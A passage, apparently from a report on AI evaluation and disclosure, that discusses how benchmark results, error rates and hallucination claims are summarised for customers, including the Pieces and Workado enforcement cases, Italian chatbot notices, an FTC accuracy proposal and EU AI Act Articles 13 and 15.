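MLCommons has since added results in French, with the same five grades and a mention of noise from automatic evaluation. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues used the five grades for a companion test in which the harmful requests are disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They kept the boundaries between grades but changed which models can set the reference. In 2025 a reference model had to have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size), and the limit is now about 31 billion. The second-best model in a larger pool is at least as safe as the second-best in a smaller one, so on the same prompts the change can make the grading stricter but not more lenient. A customer comparing a grade from 2025 with one from 2026 would need to know this.

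The companion test also has published error rates for its grader, based on 859 responses that people had checked. The grader passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues say that both rates are above their target and that readers shouldn't treat the scores as precise, but they consider the grader stable enough for relative grades.

A reader can't use those error rates to correct the scores. If the grader had flagged 37.9% of safe responses in the full test, and a larger share of unsafe ones, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses. It flagged only 18.65% of responses to disguised requests, so the 859 checked responses must have been harder to grade, perhaps because they contained fewer plain refusals. Nobody outside MLCommons can tell how often the grader was wrong in the full test, which produced the grades.

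*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 benchmarks on the precautions their makers take against misleading users. AILuminate had the best average. It scored 86 out of 100 for intelligibility, the highest of any benchmark, partly because only its makers had studied how potential users read the results. Its lowest score was 51, for comprehensiveness, which concerns whether users might think the benchmark covers more than it does. Some of the raters had also worked on AILuminate, and the scores measure precautions taken, not mistakes that readers made. Still, it is plausible that a benchmark would do well on intelligibility and worse on comprehensiveness, because people readily apply a grade they understand to things the test didn't measure.

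### Evaluation Cards and the missing details

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, is an online service that collects published test results and adds information about where each came from and what its publisher left out. Unlike AILuminate, it has no grades or pass marks.

The design draws on a review of 52 papers and on the 12 interviews with technical and policy readers mentioned earlier. The abstract reports ten interviews, but the participants' labels add up to 12. All the policy readers wanted clear conclusions, since their jobs leave little time to piece together technical details.

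The service therefore opens in a summary view, from which specialists can switch to a research view of the same records. Where the research view lists missing settings by name, the summary view has a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark also has a short note under three fixed headings. For the hypothetical assistant's test, the note might read:

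- **What it measures:** How often the assistant gives a false or unsupported answer to a legal research question.
- **Main caveat:** The provider's own staff wrote and graded the questions.
- **Intended for:** Law firms deciding how much of the assistant's work to check.

Unlike a grade, this shows the reader what the 12% means and who is responsible for it. But it has room for only one main caveat. A tax lawyer would rather have read that the test had no questions about tax, and a firm that works with new legislation would rather have read about the 40% error rate on amended statutes.

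Some of the 12 participants praised the service, and one called the time it saves "huge". The researchers have not yet systematically tested whether it helps people understand results better.

They have, however, used it to audit about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The audit explains why it is so hard to write a good summary of somebody else's test:

| Finding | Share | Of what |
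|---|---|---|
| At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure |
| Documentation fields filled in, for the median benchmark | 10.7% | 28 fields |
| Only one organisation had reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |

The missing settings were mostly basic ones. The model's temperature was missing in 93.9% of cases and its maximum response length in 95.6%. Where developers and independent testers had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the developers reported none of the basic settings, while the independent testers reported an average of 16.6% of them.

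The 10.7% is three fields out of 28. It probably exaggerates how poorly people document benchmarks, because the researchers collected the descriptions automatically and found a match for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark may have a good paper that their software didn't find, although a busy reader wouldn't find it quickly either.

The 98.2% is the most worrying figure for a customer because it means almost nobody has repeated these tests. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had published the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for the number of questions. Even so, a firm that has only the seller's figure should allow for another tester getting a different one.

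### One card instead of a long report

The best evidence that a single page can help readers of AI documents comes from an experiment in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). Its 235 American participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each read about two invented supermarket systems, one that identified shoppers by their faces at the checkout and one that read licence plates in the car park. They received a full impact assessment report for one system and a one-page card for the other. The card listed the system's purpose, legal risk level, benefits, risks and the measures against them, technical details and a contact for complaints. Participants then wrote an email for or against using the system.

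Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used:

| Readers | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

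The card helped the experts at least as much as it did the public, so a provider shouldn't assume that professional customers want the long version. But a compliance expert preferred the report because it allowed a more thorough analysis, and a developer who used the card worried that it might leave something out.

It is less clear that the card improved anyone's judgement. Emails got the top rating for varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which are also the card's headings, so a writer could score well by following the card. Participants could recommend or reject either system, and no choice counted as wrong, so the experiment did not measure whether the card led to better decisions.

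### Coloured labels and nutrition labels

Some researchers want to shorten the one-page summary further, to something like the European Union's energy label for washing machines. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed two such labels to 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. The labels gave image-recognition models coloured ratings for energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness, and an overall rating.

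Participants liked how quickly they could read the labels. One said a label let him decide immediately, and others expected labels to be useful in meetings with managers and customers. But several misunderstood them. One participant asked what green should mean to him. Another thought "robustness", which here meant resistance to deliberately altered images, meant that the model rarely hallucinated. Others didn't notice that the small icons were coloured until they saw the second label.

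The colours were relative, like AILuminate's grades. On such a label, the hypothetical assistant's 12% rate could be green if most competing products had a rate of 20%, and a lawyer might think green meant they could stop checking.

Participants also couldn't see how the overall rating combined the separate ones. The weights can change which product ranks higher. Suppose the hypothetical assistant gets 9 out of 10 for its filter and 4 for accuracy, and a competitor gets 5 and 7. With equal weights, the assistant leads by 6.5 to 6. If accuracy counts double, the competitor leads by 6.3 to 5.7. Some participants wanted to set the weights themselves, which would suit customers using an interactive website. But if each vendor could choose the weights for its own printed label, the labels would no longer be comparable.

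A label can also change what people care about. Before participants saw the labels, they talked mostly about whether a system worked well. After seeing energy use on the labels, they mentioned it as often as accuracy. If a label for a legal tool showed refusal coverage but no hallucination rate, buyers might pay more attention to the filter and forget about the citations.

The study had only sixteen participants, some of whom knew the researchers, so it cannot show how common these misunderstandings are. The participants also disagreed about who should issue a label. Many wanted a central, independent authority, while others worried that an authority could be bribed, or preferred a public method that anyone could rerun. Earlier studies that Fischer and colleagues cite reached different conclusions about whether labels raise trust.

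Nutrition labels keep the figures separate and usually give no overall rating. Bogucka and colleagues describe an AI version called AI Nutrition Facts, which lists details including the type of model, whether a person oversees it and how long the service keeps a customer's data. They also describe the Open Ethics Label, which is based on energy labels and covers the origin of the data and the kind of algorithm. This information is useful to a law firm, which needs to know how a vendor treats confidential documents, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide which citations to read.

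A more recent proposal does report behaviour. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations to see how they might affect users' wellbeing. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The researchers present the results as nutrition labels, with scores that readers can trace back to the underlying measures and conversations. Such links are worth including in any short format because they let sceptical readers check the evidence without making everyone else read it.

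Food labels are easy to compare because regulators decide what counts as fat or sugar and how to state the amounts. AI vendors still choose their own definition of a hallucination and their own denominator for the hallucination rate, so the figures on two vendors' labels may not be comparable.

### The drug facts box

The drug facts box is a one-page format from medicine that researchers have tested by checking whether readers got the facts right. It is a table that describes what a drug is for and lists how often each benefit and side effect occurred in people who took it and in people who took a placebo or another treatment.

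*Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials with about 450 American adults. One group saw magazine advertisements for drugs with the usual dense page of small print, and the other saw the same advertisements with a drug facts box in place of the small print. When asked to choose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of the people with the box picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those without it. In the other trial, 72% of those with the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those without it.

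These effects are much larger than those of most warnings and displays in the previous section. This may be partly because the small print that the box was compared with didn't present the benefits clearly at all. The box also had better data than an AI provider usually has. Its figures came from clinical trials, and a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas a provider can replace a model overnight.

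Two features of the box would also work well in reports on AI systems. It gives a plain rate for each outcome instead of a combined score, so readers can decide whether a side effect matters to them. It also has a comparison column. A lawyer who reads that the hypothetical assistant gives bad answers to 12% of questions would want to know how often lawyers make the same mistakes without it.

### A one-page statement for the hypothetical assistant

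With the results from earlier sections, the provider of the hypothetical assistant could give customers this page:

| **Hypothetical legal research assistant** | **Reliability statement** |
|---|---|
| **Use** | Finding and summarising US statutes and court decisions, for lawyers who check the sources before relying on an answer. |
| **What we count as a bad answer** | An answer with at least one statement that is false or that the cited source does not support. |
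| **Test result** | We asked 500 questions. The assistant answered 390 correctly, gave 60 bad answers (12%, 95% interval 9.4% to 15.1%) and replied "I don't know" to 50. On settled contract, employment and procedural law, the rate of bad answers was 4% (2.5% to 6.4%). |
| **In a working day** | If you ask 20 questions like those in our test, expect two or three bad answers on average. |
| **Without the assistant** | We have not measured how often lawyers make such errors on their own. |
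| **Prohibited requests** | The filter refused 970 of 1,000 (97%) and missed 30. |
| **Legitimate requests** | The filter wrongly refused 40 of 2,000 (2%), or about two a week at 20 requests a day. Many of our test requests were chosen to look suspicious, so you may see fewer. |
| **Known failure: amended statutes** | If a legislature changed the statute in the past 12 months, the assistant may quote the old wording as current law. This happened on 24 of 60 questions (40%, 29% to 53%). The link will still open a real statute. Compare the wording with the legislature's website. |
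| **Known failure: maritime law** | Bad answers to 20 of 40 questions (50%, 35% to 65%). They look like the good ones. Use another source. |
| **Known failure: long conversations** | The assistant may go on applying one state's law after you move to a case in another. We have not measured how often. Start a new conversation for each case. |
| **Not tested** | Tax law. Languages other than English, apart from 12 questions in Spanish. Repeated attempts to get past the filter. |
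| **Who tested** | Our own staff wrote and graded the questions. Nobody outside the company has checked the results. |
| **Version and date** | Version 2.4 with standard settings, tested in October 2026. These results do not apply once we change the underlying model. |
| **Full results** | Customers can see every question, response and grade under a confidentiality agreement. |

The page gives all three counts so that readers can use any denominator. It shows the 4% next to the 12% because a firm that handles mostly settled law and saw only the 12% would expect three times as many errors as it will get.

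The "Who tested" row should stay, although it is probably the first of the unflattering rows that a sales department would ask to remove. A customer who knows that the seller graded its own test can ask for a sample of the responses and regrade them.

Even this page doesn't mention that two careful graders might disagree about some answers, or that the five or so worst errors could matter more than all the rest. A regulator would also want the prohibited requests broken down by type, since missing 30 requests for help with fraud is very different from missing 30 for help with parking fines.

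The provider could test the page before publishing it by giving it to 30 lawyers, giving a generic warning to another 30, and asking both groups questions that have right answers, as in the drug facts trials. It could ask, for example, whether a working link is enough to confirm a quotation from a statute amended in June, how many bad answers to expect in 20, and whether they can rely on the assistant for a question about income tax. If most of the lawyers with the page got the first question wrong, the provider would know which row to rewrite.

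### The same statement in two sentences

Sooner or later someone will want to put the result in an email or a product listing. A fair version in two sentences might be:

> In our October 2026 test, the assistant gave false or unsupported answers to 60 of 500 legal questions (12%). The rate was 40% for questions on recently amended statutes and 50% for questions on maritime law. Read the current text of every source it cites before you rely on an answer, and do not use it for tax law, which we have not tested.

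This summary keeps the overall error rate, the two worst subjects, one untested area and a way to deal with the errors. It omits the range, so the 12% looks more exact than it is. It also omits the 50 abstentions, so many readers will assume that the assistant answered the other 440 questions correctly, which would make it 88% accurate instead of 78%.

A firm that handles only employment disputes doesn't see the figure it needed most, the 4% for settled law, so it may check more than it has to or decide against using the assistant. No customer sees the warning about long conversations. Customers also can't tell from the two sentences that the provider graded its own test, although the word "our" hints at it.

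The filter has vanished completely. For most law firms that is probably the right choice, but a regulator who is worried about fraud would have learned nothing useful. The provider should write different sentences for that reader:

> In our October 2026 test, the filter refused 970 of 1,000 prohibited requests and wrongly refused 40 of 2,000 legitimate ones. We have not tested it against users who keep trying after a refusal.

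Both versions omit the version number and the address of the full page. Adding them would take about ten words and would let a reader look up everything else.

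## Over-claiming: cases and the evidence a claim needs

A sales department could cut those sentences further and end up with an over-claim. Using results from earlier sections, the hypothetical provider could make at least five kinds:

| Type of over-claim | What the provider advertises | What its tests support |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined metric | "A severe hallucination rate of only 3%" | 15 of 500 answers had an error that would change a lawyer's advice, and 60 had an error of some kind |
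| Result carried outside the tested domain | "Only 4% bad answers", in a brochure for shipping firms | 4% on settled law, 50% on maritime law |
| Precision the sample cannot support | "Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 cites an invented case", after 500 answers with none | Possibly as many as 6 in 1,000 |
| Absolute words | "Eliminates hallucinations" | 60 of 500 answers were false or unsupported |
| Omission of a known limit | "No bad answer to 88% of questions" | The same 88%, but bad answers to 40% of questions on recently amended statutes |

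The 3%, the 4% and the 88% are all real results. A regulator judging those claims has to check each number and also ask what a customer would take it to mean.

Authorities have challenged some of these types of over-claim. Texas challenged an undefined metric, the US government challenged a result applied outside the domain where it was tested, and Italy challenged an omission. Researchers, not a regulator, tested the best-known absolute promise, that some legal tools were "hallucination-free".

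### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals supplied it with patient data in real time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital could not tell from them whether "critical" and "severe" meant different things.

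On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an agreement with the company. His office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. In its press release, the office went further and declared that its investigation had found deceptive claims. The legal allegation was only that the claims "may have violated" the state's consumer protection law, as quoted in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye.

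Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports the company's objection that the agreement did not mention safety and dealt only with how it reported hallucinations on its own severity scale. The company said it had spent several years developing that scale because the industry had no standard one for hospital summaries. The lack of a standard is a good reason to develop a scale, but it also means that a hospital could not interpret the rate without seeing the company's scale.

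Pieces paid no fine, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). It instead accepted duties that last five years, which WilmerHale summarises in *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. When Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must clearly state what the metric means and how it is calculated. It must not mislead customers about accuracy or testing methods, and it must disclose limitations that it knows of or could reasonably discover, along with any misuse that makes errors more likely.

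The agreement lets Pieces skip defining the metric if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support its advertising. An auditor could confirm that severe hallucinations were as rare as advertised, but a doctor would still not know whether a wrong dose counted as severe. Hospitals would be better off with both the audit and the definition.

Because the case settled, no court examined the figures, and the attorney general's announcement did not give a corrected rate. The public never learned how many summaries the company had checked, who had graded them, or whether an error had harmed a patient.

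The number of errors a rate implies also depends on its denominator. Pieces had recently announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 severe hallucinations. If the company was counting statements instead, and each summary had 20, the same rate would mean 1,080. To support either version of the claim, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 cases without finding a severe error, as calculated earlier. It had produced enough summaries for such a test, but that doesn't show how many it had checked. The advertised rate may have been wrong, or it may have been right under a definition that few customers had seen.

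### Workado and the 98% detector

The facts are much clearer for Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. It charged $49 a month for unlimited use of a tool that classified text as written by a person or an AI. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and told customers it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, found a different history. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did not adjust the model, and it did not test it on the marketing copy that its customers mostly submitted. The students had published three relevant results:

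| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Academic texts classified correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic texts classified correctly (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic AI-written texts recognised as AI-written | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the test result with a 1.7% error rate. On the kind of text its customers used, the model's error rate was 25.5%, about 15 times as high. Anyone who looked up the students' results could have seen this.

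The FTC also simplified the results when it announced the case in April 2025. It called 53% the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and one of its officials said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% covers only AI-written texts. If it came from the same test as the 74.5%, and half the texts in that test were AI-written, the model also correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

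Which figure matters depends on the customer. A marketer who wants to know whether other people's detectors will flag an AI-written advertisement needs the 53% figure, but a student afraid of a false accusation needs to know how often the tool flags human writing, which neither Workado's advertisement nor the FTC's announcement gave.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by a vote of 3 to 0. The order imposes no fine, but each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. Workado had to email its subscribers a notice written by the FTC. For 20 years, it must have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content.

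### What "competent and reliable evidence" asks of a test

The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines the phrase. The evidence can be a test, a study or other work based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have carried out the work and evaluated it objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. There must be enough evidence, of good enough quality and recent enough, to support the claim when considered with all the other relevant evidence.

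Workado most obviously failed that last condition. The 98.3% came from a proper test, but the students' other results contradicted the way the company used that figure. A provider that runs five tests can't satisfy the standard by reporting only the most flattering result.

The order also lists records that Workado must keep. It binds no other company, but a provider could use the list as a plan for its own file:

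| Records the order requires | What the hypothetical provider would keep |
|---|---|
| The test protocol, with reasons for the methods and metrics | Its definition of a bad answer, and why it divided by all 500 questions |
| The test data, their sources and the mix of categories | Every question, and how many covered each area of law |
| Steps taken to keep training and test data apart | A check that nobody had tuned the assistant on the test questions |
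| Reasons why the data suit the expected uses | A comparison with the questions that law firms really ask |
| Statistical analyses, including preliminary ones | The interval, the rate for each subject, and results for versions it did not release |

The fourth row would have exposed the problem with the 98.3% before any customer saw it, because nobody could have explained why research abstracts were a suitable test for advertising copy. The statistical analyses mentioned in the order include confusion matrices, tables that count right and wrong classifications separately for each category. Such a table would have kept the 53.2% from being hidden in an average. Workado must also keep any complaints or test results that cast doubt on a claim.

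The evidence has to be sufficient every time the company repeats the claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* interprets this as requiring Workado to rerun its tests each time. That seems too strict, since last month's test is still good evidence if nothing has changed. But AI detectors become outdated quickly because people keep using newer models to write, and a test on ChatGPT's writing from 2023 would be weak evidence of a detector's accuracy on text from late 2026.

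The standard sets no minimum number of test cases and does not require a confidence interval. It relies on what experts generally accept, which is hard to determine in a field where even NIST's voluntary guide to benchmarks was still a draft in January 2026. For the hypothetical assistant, 500 questions would probably support a claim of "about 12% on questions like these" but would not support a claim of "12%" for law firms in general.

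The standard also does not require an outside tester. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for the same and also wanted the company to publish the accuracy of its tools. The FTC declined. It said that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order was already adequate.

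Customers may never see the evidence either. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one. Workado has to be able to show its evidence to the FTC, but the order doesn't require it to show that evidence to customers deciding whether to subscribe.

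### Italy and the permanent notice

Unlike Pieces and Workado, which were accused of over-claiming, three companies came under investigation in Italy over concerns that they did not give users clear information about the risk of hallucinations. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on April 30 that it had closed its investigations into the AI developers DeepSeek and Mistral and the company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots.

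The most detailed account of the December 2025 DeepSeek decision is an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. DeepSeek had shown users only a short notice, not in Italian, that they were dealing with an AI and that its replies were "for reference only". DeepSeek argued that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already working to reduce them.

All three companies offered changes, and the authority accepted them without finding that any company had broken the law. Each put a permanent notice in Italian below the chat window. DeepSeek's notice tells users to "always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies". DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms and conditions, to show an extra notice in conversations about law, medicine or money, and to invest in reducing hallucinations, for instance by filtering its training data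 more carefully. NOVA AI agreed to make clear that it only passes on other chatbots' answers and does not combine or process them.

People who have never heard that chatbots invent facts probably learn something important from a general notice, provided it is in a language they can read. DeepSeek's extra notice on legal questions is more useful because it appears when an error could do real damage.

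For everyone else, the notice, like other generic warnings, gives no idea how often the chatbot errs. The announced measures set no target for the hallucination rate and do not require anyone to publish the rate.

In the 500-person experiment described earlier, even much fuller warnings lowered people's trust without making them more confident about when to use a language model. The experiment cannot show whether small print is better than no warning, because the comparison group also saw small print.

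The notice may help the company more than the user. If Air Canada's chatbot had shown one, the airline could have argued that it had warned Jake Moffatt to check the refund policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, so the argument might have failed, but it would have been stronger than the one Air Canada made.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

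In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency responded in July with a proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which is open for public comment.

The FTC reasons that AI companies advertise their systems as aiming to give the best answer they can, and customers rely on this, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may be deceiving them. In its request for comments, the FTC (2026) emphasised ideological goals and named Colorado's AI law as one that appears to force companies to alter outputs. It also argued that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict. A company could avoid liability by disclosing what it had done,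 but according to another Mondaq article, the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent, not buried in the terms of service.

The FTC's proposed policy statement addresses a different subject from the Workado case. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal concerns what a company designed a product to do, while earlier cases mostly concerned claims about what a product could do.

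The proposal does not cover ordinary hallucinations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the agency treats them as a technological limitation, distinct from deliberate design, and does not object to them "in and of themselves". But the exclusion would not protect a company that misstated how often they happen. If the hypothetical provider measured a hallucination rate of 12% and advertised 1%, the advertisement would be deceptive, and the FTC could act against the provider as it did against Workado.

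The line between a hallucination and a design choice is also less clear than the proposal assumes. A critique on Mondaq points out that developers decide how sure a model must be before it answers instead of admitting doubt. The hypothetical provider made this decision when it retrained its assistant to guess instead of abstaining. The retraining led to 40 extra bad answers, which the provider could attribute to a limit of the technology and a customer could attribute to the provider's choice. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reports that the FTC has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

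Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) object to the word "accuracy" itself in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*. They accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but argue that a language model as a whole cannot be "accurate", just as a search engine's algorithm cannot. They also consider the proposal unconstitutional because it would let the government decide which outputs are acceptable.

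Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, wants to keep the exclusion for hallucinations but limit the rest to statements that someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to. That would suit legal research well, because a claim like "searches current statutes" can be checked. The hypothetical assistant would do badly on that claim, since it quotes the old wording of 40% of recently amended statutes.

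Several critics focus on state laws. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress can override state AI laws and that obeying such a law does not deceive anyone. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Even the R Street Institute, which shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws, opposes federal policing of AI systems' output in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026).

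The comment period closed on July 31, and by late September 2026 the FTC had neither adopted a final version nor given a date for one. In a final statement, the agency would explain how it intends to apply the law it already enforces, but the statement would not be binding law. The Workado order is a better guide for a provider that plans to publish a hallucination rate.

*The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta) describes how the FTC set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr as part of a move away from enforcement that might burden innovation. The agency has continued to pursue companies for deceptive claims about what their AI products can do.

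### Claims made to business customers

The FTC gives no extra leeway to a provider that sells only to professional buyers such as law firms or hospitals. Many of its recent cases over exaggerated AI claims concern statements made to other businesses, and an August 2026 article on Mondaq reports that the same standard of proof applies however sophisticated the buyer is. Texas has likewise applied its consumer protection law to claims made to hospitals (Hogan Lovells, *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health*).

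This is clearly right for rare errors, because professionals can't check their rates either. Suppose a hospital product is advertised as producing 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, but the true rate is ten times that. A hospital that carefully checked 1,000 summaries would have about a 90% chance of finding no severe hallucinations, and would probably conclude that the advertised rate was accurate.

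Sayyed notes that the FTC's long-standing policy is to look closely before it brings a case over products that are cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because the market tends to punish deception about them. A law firm can judge in an afternoon whether it likes the assistant's writing, but it can't easily check whether the assistant misquotes one decision in 500, so it depends on the seller's evidence for that.

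A company that never speaks to the final customer can also be liable. The FTC has charged suppliers that gave other businesses deceptive marketing material to pass on. If the hypothetical provider gave a reseller a brochure that stated the 4% rate without saying it applied only to settled law, the provider could be liable even if the reseller sent the brochure to shipping firms in good faith.

Testimonials cannot replace a test. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements but cannot enforce its decisions, has criticised AI companies for basing productivity claims on users' impressions instead of measurements. If 90% of lawyers in a survey called the assistant reliable, the provider would have evidence that they were satisfied, but not about false quotations, because the lawyers may not have noticed them.

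### Whether liability leads companies to publish nothing

Pieces and Workado both got into trouble over a numerical claim. A competitor that had measured nothing and called its product "trusted by professionals" would have given the authorities much less to challenge. American law generally treats slogans as puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. Sayyed puts "Like an expert in your pocket" in this category. A specific claim that can be proved false needs evidence, and good intentions are no defence against a charge of deception.

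A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the hypothetical provider to delete the 12% and keep the slogan. Pieces, for example, said it had spent years working out how to classify hallucinations by severity, and it was then accused of deception in a press release. If other companies conclude that measuring errors is risky, customers will know less than they did before.

The liability is narrower than this objection suggests. The FTC acted against Workado because the company claimed more than its test had shown, not because its detector made mistakes. Had Workado advertised 98.3% on academic text and at best 74.5% on other writing, it would have sold fewer subscriptions, but the FTC would have had little to object to. Similarly, "60 bad answers to 500 questions in October 2026" stays true even if one firm later gets bad answers to 17.6% of its questions, as long as the provider explains what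 kind of questions it tested. Neither Pieces nor Workado paid a fine, but both had to accept years of restrictions.

Saying too little also carries risks. The Italian companies had to change their products because of what they left out, and Pieces must now disclose limitations whether or not it publishes a rate.

But companies can easily meet these duties without measuring anything. The Italian authority mainly obtained a permanent one-sentence notice, and the FTC refused to make Workado publish its accuracy. The objection is partly right, because a company that prints a general warning and a slogan still runs less legal risk than one that publishes a careful error rate. Buyers can change this by making the figures a condition of sale. If a law firm will not sign without the test counts and the definition of a bad answer, a provider that does not publish them loses a customer.

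## What regulators require and can use

A law firm can refuse to buy a product that comes without test figures, but a job applicant or a defendant has no contract with the company whose AI helps decide their case. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for such high-risk systems. The National Law Review's list of them includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The act also covers tools that help judges research the law, but not the same tools when an ordinary law firm uses them. Suppose the provider adapts the hypothetical research assistant to European law, gets the same test results and sells it to a court.

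### Articles 13 and 15

The basic rule is in *Article 15*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the act. A high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level and does not define accuracy.

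From the same 500 questions, the hypothetical provider could declare an accuracy of 78% (questions answered correctly), 88% (questions without a bad answer) or 98.3% (statements that were true and supported). Recital 74 of the EU AI Act urges providers to describe performance without misleading statements. Giving only the 98.3% figure would probably mislead a judge who has to decide how much to check. Recitals help courts interpret the act but don't create duties of their own.

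The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain. The one-page statement that the provider wrote for law firms would cover only part of it:

| Article 13 requires | In the hypothetical one-page statement |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Yes |
| Tested level of accuracy, with its metrics | Yes, with all three counts |
| Level of accuracy that the deployer can expect | Only for users whose questions resemble the test |
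| Known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy | Three known failures |
| Performance for specific groups of people, when appropriate | No |
| Changes that the provider has planned in advance | No, only a warning that a new model makes the results invalid |
| Measures for human oversight | Partly, as advice on what to compare |
| Contact details, hardware, maintenance and, where relevant, logs | No |

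The requirement in the third row is the hardest to meet. Article 13 covers both the accuracy the provider tested and the accuracy "which can be expected". The expected accuracy would be much lower for a court that hears many shipping cases, as it was for the shipping firm described earlier. The provider can't calculate it for every court in advance, but it can publish the accuracy rate for each subject.

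Refusals get much less attention. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, presumably including some attacks on a filter. Neither article mentions refusal coverage or over-refusal, so a provider could apparently comply without telling the court how often the filter blocks a judge's legitimate questions about fraud.

### Where "concise" conflicts with "complete"

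Under Article 13, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The hypothetical provider can easily make them both correct and clear, but making them more complete also makes them less concise. Of the 60 bad answers, 44 were on recently amended statutes or maritime law, and two rows of a table are enough to describe them. The other 16 were on settled law. If each had a different cause and took 100 words to explain, the provider would have to add 1,600 words to cover about a quarter of the errors, and a judge would be less likely to read the two rows that matter most.

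Leaving out the 16 is also risky, because one of them might be an answer that reversed the outcome of a case, which could do more harm than several outdated quotations.

The article allows a digital format, so the provider could put the most important failures on the first page and link each one to the details. A circumstance belongs on the first page if a judge who knew about it would use the assistant differently. This layout would also suit the policy readers who wanted clear conclusions in the interviews described earlier. But the law does not say whether information two clicks away counts towards completeness, and a provider might be tempted to put the embarrassing parts there.

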